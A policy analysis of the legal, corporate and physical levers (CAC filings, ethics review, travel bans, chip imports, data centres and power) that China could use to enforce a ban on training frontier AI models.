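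Sixty-seven per cent of 5,822 is about 3,900, five times the number of services that had passed the model filing by the end of 2025. Algorithm filing is easier than model filing, and one company can file several algorithms. Some local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm, so part of the growth may reflect companies collecting subsidies. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure how effective the registry is, and they doubt whether officials can verify all the technical detail that companies submit.

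The registry would still help the CAC contact companies in an emergency, because it lists the legal representative and a responsible employee at nearly every company that offers AI to the public. Three-quarters of the organisations have only one entry, while Tencent has 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. The CAC should also know roughly how large each filed model is, because the model filing covers the scale of the model and its training data as well as the service.

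The CAC knows much less about what a company will do next. DeepSeek had only two entries by November 2025. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. The CAC therefore knew in mid-2024 that DeepSeek had an AI product, but the filing could not have described a model that DeepSeek had yet to finish, and the company had no duty to announce that it was training one.

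### The exemption for research

The CAC has this gap in its knowledge because the 2023 measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". Removing this exemption would be an obvious first step towards regulating training.

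Article 7 of the rules requires providers to train with lawful data and base models, and to improve the quality of their data. Article 19 requires them to explain to inspectors where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithm works. But these duties fall on providers of services to the public. Inspectors can ask a company how it trained the model behind its public chatbot, but they have much weaker grounds to ask about a larger model that it is training for its own use.

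The CAC could try to narrow the exemption by reading "the public" broadly, since the measures do not define the term. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023), a lawyers' note, expected regulators to decide case by case until they issued more guidance. A broad reading might include a model that a company offers only to business customers, or one that thousands of employees and contractors use. This would bring some unreleased products into the system, but it would not cover a model still in training, because such a model has no users.

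A company can therefore train a model of any size in China without telling the CAC.

### Ethics review before a project begins

Newer trial measures on the ethics review of AI do apply to research. The industry ministry, MIIT, and nine other government departments announced them on 3 April 2026, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. The Chinese text is dated 20 March and took effect when issued. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, even if no product is offered to the public.

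Geopolitechs' blog post *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation of all 37 articles of the rules. Every company, university or institute that works on AI has to set up an ethics committee. The head of a project covered by the rules applies to this committee for review, or to an outside review centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application describes the project's aims, funding, staff, algorithms and data sources, as well as the hardware and software it is meant to produce. It also has to include a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

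At least five members of the committee meet to consider the application. They look at six subjects, including fairness, privacy and whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it. The committee reviews approved projects again at least once a year and can suspend or end them if the risks have changed.

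For some projects, a panel of outside experts has to check the committee's decision. The measures list three kinds:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

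After the committee's first review, the organisation applies for a second review by experts. Companies owned by the central government and universities directly under it apply to the responsible ministry, and everyone else applies to the province. DeepSeek and Alibaba would therefore apply to Zhejiang, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu to Beijing. The experts have another 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. According to an official explanation in China Electronics News, the experts check both whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and whether it followed the rules. Listed projects have follow-up reviews at least every six months.

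The second item on the list could cover most frontier models. Its wording resembles Article 17, which the CAC applies to every public chatbot, but the item refers to development. On a broad reading, a developer would need expert approval before training a large language model. The third item might cover AI agents that act in dangerous settings, although it is limited to decision-making systems and does not mention general-purpose models.

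None of the three items is based on the amount of computing or a model's general capability. A small model that writes political posts could need expert approval, while a much larger one built only for chemistry or mathematics might not. The measures let MIIT and MOST adjust the list as needed, so they could add any project above a certain number of FLOP, perhaps within days. An emergency procedure normally limits a review to 72 hours, or limits the committee's part to 36 hours if an expert review must follow.

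Ethics review is the closest thing in China's current rules to a permit for training. Developers apply before work starts, government-appointed experts review sensitive projects, and committees can stop work already under way. If the leadership wanted a ban within days, officials could use this existing procedure, telling the provinces to reject every new project above the limit and the committees to suspend those already under way.

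A ban that relied on ethics review alone would be weak. The first reviewers work for the developer, or for a centre that the developer pays, and a project reaches the provincial experts only if the developer declares it and describes it honestly. The measures are also only a ministry rule, so they cannot create a licence and must rely on statutes for penalties.

Article 26 creates another gap, because expert re-examination may be unnecessary where a filing system already makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition of approval or part of its supervision. The 2023 measures require providers to respect ethics, so a developer could argue that its future chatbot does not need re-examination because it will go through the CAC anyway. The check would then happen just before release instead of before training. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of an ethics review with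 their algorithm filing, which would connect the two systems, but no article of the measures requires this.

The system is also very new. In May 2026 MIIT began piloting practical ways to carry out the reviews in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Provinces still working out how to run an ordinary review would probably struggle to judge frontier training runs in 72 hours.

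### Enforcement so far

The CAC has more enforcement experience than the ethics committees, nearly all of it with products and content. In April 2025 it began a three-month national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unfiled services, tools for making fake videos of people, and missing labels on AI-generated material. In June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content.

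Shanghai's internet regulator reported that, in this phase, large platforms in the city removed about 820,000 pieces of content, penalised some 1,400 accounts and took down about 2,700 AI agents. The regulator also opened cases against several generative AI websites that had refused to correct violations. Officials can evidently clear thousands of products from the market within weeks, at least during a campaign. But the platforms carried out most of the removals, and they could find the offending agents because the agents were visible to users, unlike a training run, which has no public page for a platform to take down.

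A company that breaks the 2023 measures faces the fines in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, Article 21 of the measures lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue, a suspension would usually cost more than the fine.

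### What refusing or withdrawing a filing could stop

The CAC could carry out a service ban with its current powers and staff, and the main chatbots could be offline within days. It could immediately stop approving new models, since the model filing has no deadline, and order the large developers to suspend existing services. Some app stores already require a filing number before they list a new product, so they could remove the affected apps quickly. If a company moved its chatbot to a server abroad, Article 20 would let the CAC ask other agencies to block it.

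The 2025 standard requires models installed on phones and other devices to go through an official channel when a user first activates them, and to receive updates whenever the device is online. A provider could probably use these functions to disable its own products. Some copies would still keep running, because neither the provider nor the CAC has such a connection to open weights that people have already downloaded.

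The filing system is less suitable for a ban on publishing model weights. The 2023 measures define a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, including through an API, and a developer that only uploads weights does not clearly fit this definition. The CAC could still tell a company that it will lose the filing for its chatbot if it publishes the weights of its next model, and Alibaba or Moonshot would have good reason to comply. The licences in the draft export controls would be a better basis for a lasting rule, because they deal with the transfer of the weights themselves.

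The current system cannot ban training. A filing is refused only after training has finished, and withdrawing one removes the product but leaves the model and the computers in place. The CAC could use its power over products to get information about training, for instance by requiring developers to disclose planned runs to keep their filings. This would be closer to informal guidance than to law, and it would work on companies with a service to lose. A laboratory that has released nothing has no filing to withdraw, so officials would have to reach it through its owners, staff or supply of computing power.

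## State control over the leading AI companies and their staff

The party-state can put pressure on a laboratory's owners, managers and engineers even if the laboratory has released nothing. It has done this to people at several AI companies, usually over money, secrets or content and hardly ever over research. The table lists the legal basis for each means of control separately from the evidence that officials have used it.

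| Means | Published basis | Use on an AI company | Evidence of that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law | DeepSeek, Moonshot and five others, 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Informal guidance | None | Advice to AI founders to avoid the United States, 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Party committee | Party constitution, Company Law | ByteDance | Company statements |
| 1% state shareholding with a board seat | Rules on online news | ByteDance, 2021 | Company registry |
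| State investment | Ordinary company law | Zhipu, 2025; DeepSeek, 2026 | Announcements for Zhipu; unnamed sources for DeepSeek |
| Approval of share listings | Securities rules | Zhipu and MiniMax | Public filings |
| Reversal of a foreign purchase | Foreign Investment Law | Manus, 2026 | Official announcement |
| Travel approval | None for private firms | DeepSeek and Alibaba, 2026 | Unnamed sources |
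| Exit ban | Exit and Entry Administration Law, State Council Order 841 | Founders of Manus, 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Detention | Criminal Procedure Law, Supervision Law | A Tencent executive, about 2020 | Press reports; Tencent confirmed an investigation |

### Summons and informal guidance

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models on a large scale. The CAC then summoned all seven before concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. It sent officials to both companies' offices to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). Both articles are based on The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential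 Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. No outcome seems to have become public.

Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and used the answers as training data. It counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Some of the exchanges involved a case-management system for a city's police, or footage from cameras near military sites. Stan (2026) points out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's use of Claude was larger, but the investigation does not focus on Alibaba. The CAC was apparently much more concerned about the leak of Chinese secrets than about how these companies train their models.

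The CAC moved quickly, since news of its investigation came out within twelve days of Anthropic's report. But if the allegations are true, DeepSeek was sending an American company more than 850,000 exchanges a day, some containing police data, and the CAC seems to have acted only after that company complained. Nobody abroad could report a training run that used only Chinese computers.

Officials also give companies guidance, which is even less formal than a summons. They have told companies which chips to buy, and in 2025 they told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* describes directives that require government approval for American investment in Moonshot, ByteDance or StepFun, another model developer. Companies have good reason to comply, because the same government decides on their filings, export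 licences and share listings.

### Party committees, shareholders and investors

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before management takes them. Formally, the committee in a private company has no such power, and its job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

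In April 2018, regulators permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day and promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The secretary of ByteDance's Party committee was also the company's editor-in-chief, which made sense for supervising news and videos, but an editor would probably not notice an unauthorised training run. The committee would be more useful in enforcing a training ban if it included the engineers who run the computing clusters, because they would know what was running and could face Party discipline for hiding it.

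State shareholders can also get board seats. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A related state company took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. People usually call these stakes *golden shares*, because they bring rights out of proportion to their size. The CAC's 2017 rules on online news provide for them at news services, but no published rule seems to do so for AI developers. No such stake is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. A state director would be entitled to ask management about its training plans and get an answer, but would depend on management to tell the truth.

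Ordinary state investment is growing. In March 2025, Zhipu raised money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In October 2026, DeepSeek, which began with a hedge fund's money, was close to completing a funding round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard based on unnamed sources. The battery maker CATL and Tencent were among the largest investors, and the state backs many of the others.

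The government also controls how developers raise money from the public. Since March 2023, mainland companies have had to file with the securities regulator before listing shares abroad or in Hong Kong, and the government can stop any listing it believes would endanger national security. DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, which would also need the regulator's consent.

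These financial controls would be a slow way to stop training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it published the cost of its V3 model, the run would cost roughly $140 million. That excludes salaries and failed experiments, but it is less than 1 per cent of DeepSeek's new funding. Even if the state blocked the listing, DeepSeek could go on training for years. State investors might also oppose a ban, because they would lose much of the money they had just invested.

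### The Manus case

The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus is the best-documented case of the party-state overruling an AI company's owners. Butterfly Effect, founded in Beijing in 2022, released the Manus agent in March 2025. After the American venture fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Reincorporating there let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms.

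Reports differ on how complete the move to Singapore was. IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, reports that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, which follows the Financial Times, reports that the main engineers moved to Singapore a few months before the sale. The difference matters for judging how far China's power extended, because the police could easily have reached a team in Wuhan.

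It took about eight months to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had led the negotiations himself and agreed the deal in little more than ten days, according to 盧 (2026), in *中國叫停Meta收購案後 Manus恢復獨立運營 原創始團隊繼續掌舵*.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta announces the purchase, for about $2 billion | 0 |
| January 2026 | MOFCOM, the NDRC and the antitrust regulator are reviewing the deal | 3 to 33 |
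| March 2026 | Officials summon the founders to Beijing and bar them from leaving China | 62 to 92 |
| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC announces the order to reverse the deal | 119 |
| By 12 June 2026 | Meta has cut its operational and data links with Manus | 165 |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells its users to prepare for the separation | 225 |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus operates independently again | 246 |

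Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) gives the exact dates of the announcement, the order and the separation. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes the reviews in January. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) describes the situation in June.

*Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) explains that Beijing first examined whether the deal broke the rules on export controls and technology transfer. MOFCOM is responsible for both. The order came from a different procedure, the security review of foreign investment, whose office is in the NDRC. The Foreign Investment Law makes the result of such a review final, so Meta could not appeal. The NDRC gave no public reasons, according to the AFP report *La start-up d'IA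 Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* (Boursorama, 2026). The draft export controls in Announcement 48 would also require a licence for similar sales.

The government put pressure on the founders before it issued the order. By March, Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, were in China and could not leave. RTP reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the exit ban and that Xiao had told employees he expected to return to Singapore soon. It is not publicly known whether he has returned. The order had limited legal force outside China, so the founders' presence in Beijing may have been one of the government's strongest advantages.

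Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, all earlier investors in Manus, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Under the terms RTP reported, Benchmark would not take part, and Tencent would buy most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder. In April, someone briefed on the NDRC's thinking had told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and President Trump. This view, which The Decoder and others repeated, turned out to be wrong, but it seemed reasonable because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products.

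The Manus case shows that China can reverse a transaction between an American company and a Singaporean one if it has leverage over the people involved. The 119 days before the order are only weak evidence of how fast Beijing would act in an emergency, since it was also preparing for a summit and had no need to hurry. The case is better evidence of what officials wanted to stop, because they undid the sale but let development of the technology continue. Manus kept updating its agent and prepared a second version during the investigation, and regulators assured it that its business would not suffer once the sale was undone. The founders are back in charge, and annual recurring revenue is expected to stay above $300 million, according to RTP's report.

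### Travel limits and exit bans

China has tightened control over travel by AI staff in several steps. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their plans for foreign travel. After the 2025 advice to avoid the United States, officials began requiring some people in 2026 to get approval before any trip abroad. Bloomberg reported this in May, in an article that The Straits Times carried under the title *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Bloomberg named DeepSeek and Alibaba, and reported that the people affected included founders, researchers and executives.

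In late September Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people are on the list.

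The approval system does not appear in published law. State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, deals with exit bans. The lawyers 宋 and 管 stress in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that it adds no general duty to seek approval. China has long limited the travel of officials, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. It seems to apply similar limits to private AI firms through informal guidance.

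Exit bans have a clearer legal basis. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, allows State Council departments to stop anyone who may endanger national security from leaving. Article 4 of Order 841 extends exit bans to citizens who break export control or technology trade rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit for these bans, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). The authorities need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), warns that people could easily lose even the few protections in the text because officials define national security so broadly. The CAC has replied that the rules target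 illegal cross-border activity and do not affect ordinary travellers.

Training a model in China breaks no export rule, so Article 4 would not apply to an engineer who kept working after a training ban. It could apply to one who tried to take restricted methods to a laboratory abroad. This would still help, because a ban would leave thousands of skilled people with less to do, and foreign companies would want to hire them. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said it was unsurprising that China wants to stop its talent leaving for enormous salaries in America. Beijing built its border controls to protect Chinese AI development, but they could also help enforce a ban.

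In enforcing a training ban, the list of people whose travel is restricted may be more useful than the restrictions themselves. Officials choose people by their individual importance to the country rather than by rank or employer, so some agency must have assessed who matters in Chinese AI. It could summon these people first, have them explain their current projects and hold them personally responsible for stopping. But Bloomberg notes that the restrictions may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials think of adding them to the list.

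### Detention

The police can hold a criminal suspect for up to 37 days before a formal arrest. In national security cases they can also confine a suspect at a location of their choice for up to six months. The Party's anti-corruption investigators can separately detain people under the Supervision Law, mainly officials and those suspected of bribing them.

In February 2021 Tencent confirmed that the authorities were investigating one of its executives, Zhang Feng, for alleged personal corruption, after press reports that they had detained him. The case did not concern AI research, and no detention over training a model seems to have become public. Until the legislature made unauthorised training a crime, the police would need to suspect some other offence, such as leaking state secrets or illegal business operations. They could probably find one for an executive who openly defied the leadership,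 but it would be harder for hundreds of engineers who had followed their employer's instructions.

### How much influence the companies have

Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual report in January 2025, and Liang attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs a month later. Lei Jun, who runs Xiaomi, is a delegate to the National People's Congress. These roles and meetings give companies access to the leadership but aren't evidence that the companies change policy.

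There is better evidence that companies influence the details of rules. The CAC weakened its 2023 draft on generative AI after consultation, and several developers helped write the standard it now uses to test their chatbots. Ministries had been consulting the industry on the export controls since the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. On 22 October, six days after the draft controls appeared, the account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use overseas, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The post was meant to reassure companies, so it may exaggerate how easy the process is. If it is accurate, officials can handle a leading developer's case within days,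 and here they did so to let the developers continue.

China has few leading AI developers, which makes them easier to control but harder to do without, because closing two or three would remove a large part of the country's most advanced AI work. The police and other state bodies also use their products, if Anthropic's account is right. The leadership has acted against valuable companies before, including Ant and Didi, but agencies that have spent years promoting DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably argue for narrow limits and many exceptions.

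This influence should be weakest at the start of an emergency, because a leadership that wanted to act within days would skip consultation. It would return when officials had to decide what the ban covered, because the people who understand those questions best mostly work for the developers. The questions would include whether a developer could improve an existing model or train a large system for medical research.

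### From a single order to daily checks

Compliance with a training ban would be harder to check than compliance with an order to reverse a sale, which officials can confirm in the share register, or a travel ban, which border guards enforce by checking passports. Researchers can often do forbidden work on the same computers they use for permitted work. Developers would presumably still run their chatbots, correct faults in existing models and carry out small experiments, and a manager could describe part of the work on a new frontier model as any of these.

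Inspectors would therefore need records of what ran on each cluster, on how many chips and for how long, and enough expertise to notice if the records did not make sense. Five inspectors at each of fifteen to twenty developers would be a manageable 75 to 100 people. But they would need to be experienced engineers, stay for years and be independent of the companies they inspected. The CAC's interviews at DeepSeek and Moonshot are the nearest known equivalent, but they concerned data the companies had already sent abroad.

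In the first months, fear of personal punishment would probably deter violations more than inspections would. A chief scientist who needs permission to take a family holiday has little reason to risk detention for another training run. I would be surprised if a leading developer openly continued a large run after the Standing Committee directly ordered it to stop.

 

Secret defiance is harder to rule out, because a manager might expect the leadership to forgive a breakthrough. Nearly all of these controls already existed in the summer of 2026, yet if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company to improve their models. A secret frontier model could be worth far more to them than the answers they got back.

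## State control over chips, data centres and electricity

Even a secret frontier training run would need thousands of specialised chips, usually in one building or a few neighbouring ones, and a large supply of electricity for weeks or months. Officials can find and disconnect a building without understanding the model being trained there, so controlling computing is the most practical way to physically enforce a training ban.

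### The chips and days behind 10²⁶ FLOP

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

days = C ÷ (n × p × u × 86,400)

Here C is the total number of operations, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses this figure in its cost estimates. At 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

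The table applies this to the draft export controls' limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and to the largest known Chinese runs, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The power column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip because an H100 is rated at 700 watts and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

| H100 chips | Days for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
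|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 116 | 579 | 7 MW |
| 10,000 | 58 | 289 | 14 MW |
| 30,000 | 19 | 96 | 42 MW |
| 100,000 | 6 | 29 | 140 MW |

With 30,000 chips, a developer could pass the limit in a little over three months, or in about 130 days if utilisation fell to 30 per cent. The site would draw as much power as 50,000 people at China's average consumption per person, including industrial use. A local grid company would notice a customer of that size, but the run would not stand out in national statistics because it would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 0.001 per cent of China's annual consumption.

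The table also shows a weakness in any limit based on cluster size. If a ban used the draft export list's figure of 10,000 accelerators, a developer with 9,999 H100s could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. Newer chips would shorten this time, since Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

A training run on Chinese chips usually needs more chips than one on Nvidia's, which makes it easier to find. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that matching one Nvidia Blackwell chip takes 4.5 to 5.1 of Huawei's newer 950-series chips. Epoch AI concluded from job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train large ones from scratch. In at least one claimed exception, Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips,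 according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. If those chips had the same rated speed as Huawei's Ascend 910C and the same utilisation as the H100s in the table, the cluster could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 75 days.

### Chinese computing at home and abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips Chinese companies own or rent total about 2.8 million *H100-equivalents*, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This unit converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table is an inference about where officials could look for records.

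| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who would have records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Customs, buyers |
| Smuggled past American controls | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Resellers, buyers, sometimes customs |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Huawei and about ten smaller makers |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | The Chinese tenant and the foreign owner |

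About 1.8 million of these are physically in China. The government may have its own count. A reader commenting on the article cited an official speech from March 2026 that gave the country's AI computing capacity as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s running at their 16-bit speed, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure, though it is unclear which chips the official total includes.

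In a companion article under the same title, ChinaTalk worked backwards from how much computing China's AI services and laboratories seem to need, and also reached 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that only 20 per cent of all Chinese chips are in use at a given moment. Assuming 10 or 30 per cent instead would give 5.6 or 1.9 million.

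Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total, with both included, would be about 14 per cent.

A forbidden training run on 30,000 H100s would need less than 2 per cent of the computing power inside China. However, its 70 million chip-hours would be almost a quarter of the 298 million that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese developers use for training in a year.

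Capital spending is the closest public guide to which companies own the most chips and data centres. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects capital spending by China's leading technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. At the June quarter's rate, annual spending would be about $40 billion for Alibaba, $31 billion for Tencent and $7 billion for Baidu.

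These four figures add up to $148 billion, of which ByteDance would account for nearly half and Alibaba for more than a quarter. The total is a rough guide, because ByteDance's figure is an upper limit and all four include buildings, ordinary servers and some equipment abroad. But it suggests that officials could slow most new construction by dealing with four companies.

### Permits, power lines and ports

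The state has several ways to stop a new data centre. One is an energy review, which the NDRC's rules require a construction project to pass before building starts if it will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site with about 400 H100s running all year would reach this threshold, and a site with 30,000 would use more than seventy times as much.

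The energy review for data centres is based on the Energy Conservation Law, so officials can lawfully keep an unapproved centre closed. They could fairly easily add a question about AI training to the application. The review currently deals with energy, so a company that gets approval for a cloud data centre can later use it to train a model. Provincial and local governments handle most reviews, and many of them want the investment.

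Once a data centre is running, the power company has more direct control over it. State Grid supplies most of the country, China Southern Power Grid supplies five southern provinces, and both belong to the central government. They could disconnect a site within hours of an order, as power companies did with cryptocurrency mines in 2021. But a large data centre may also run payment systems, hospital records or a city's public services. Officials would therefore probably cut the power only after an operator had refused to stop, unless the site was used only for training AI.

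The state also owns some of the country's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* compares the main builders of computing centres in 2024, using figures from the Chinese magazine Caijing. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were expected to spend over 130 billion yuan together, while the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion. Local governments and state companies invested at least 27.5 billion from January to October. The central government can give orders to the managers of a state-owned operator much as it does to a ministry. But private companies have since grown faster, and Alibaba's capital spending in the June quarter of 2026 alone was 67.7 billion yuan.

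Since 2022, the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has concentrated new data-centre construction in eight regional hubs. The NDRC wants to connect them into a national network that rents out computing. The network's operators could refuse a large training job or limit how many chips one customer may use, but they would have no such control over a company's private cluster. Similarly, MIIT licenses companies that rent out data-centre services but not companies that run servers only for their own use.

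Chip supply is easier to monitor at the source. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, and its sales records would show where most of those chips first went. Customs officers can stop declared imports, and according to Tom's Hardware, they cracked down on Nvidia products in early October 2025.

### How fast Beijing redirected chip purchases

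The port checks were part of a series of measures against American chips. In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, after a ban of about three months. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only $50 million worth in the quarter to October, according to TrendForce. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban. Nvidia blamed both geopolitics and growing competition, so obedience was not the only cause of the fall, but competition could hardly have removed nearly all demand within a few months.

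In the week of 15 September the CAC gave a blunter instruction, telling companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Engadget reported that the companies then told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip. The CAC did not publish the order, and the companies seem to have responded within days.

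In August 2025, officials reportedly told data centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers (PC Gamer, *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*). By early November, they had required new data centre projects with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

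The order could affect a large part of the industry, since most Chinese data centres have had some state funding and AI projects alone have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021. There is only limited evidence of compliance. Reuters' sources knew of projects suspended before construction began, including one in a north-western province, but could not say whether the order applied nationwide. The requirement to remove installed chips is the part of the order most like a ban on AI training, and Reuters describes no case of such removal.

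The H200 is the best test of state control over chips, because it is much more powerful than the H20 and Chinese companies clearly wanted it. Washington approved its sale to China in December 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance were each preparing to order more than 200,000, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

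Beijing relaxed its position in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that it planned limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, and the NDRC was approving purchases one by one, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so either delivery would be enough to repeat China's largest known training run in about two months. In November Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China for the following quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (Mint, 2026).

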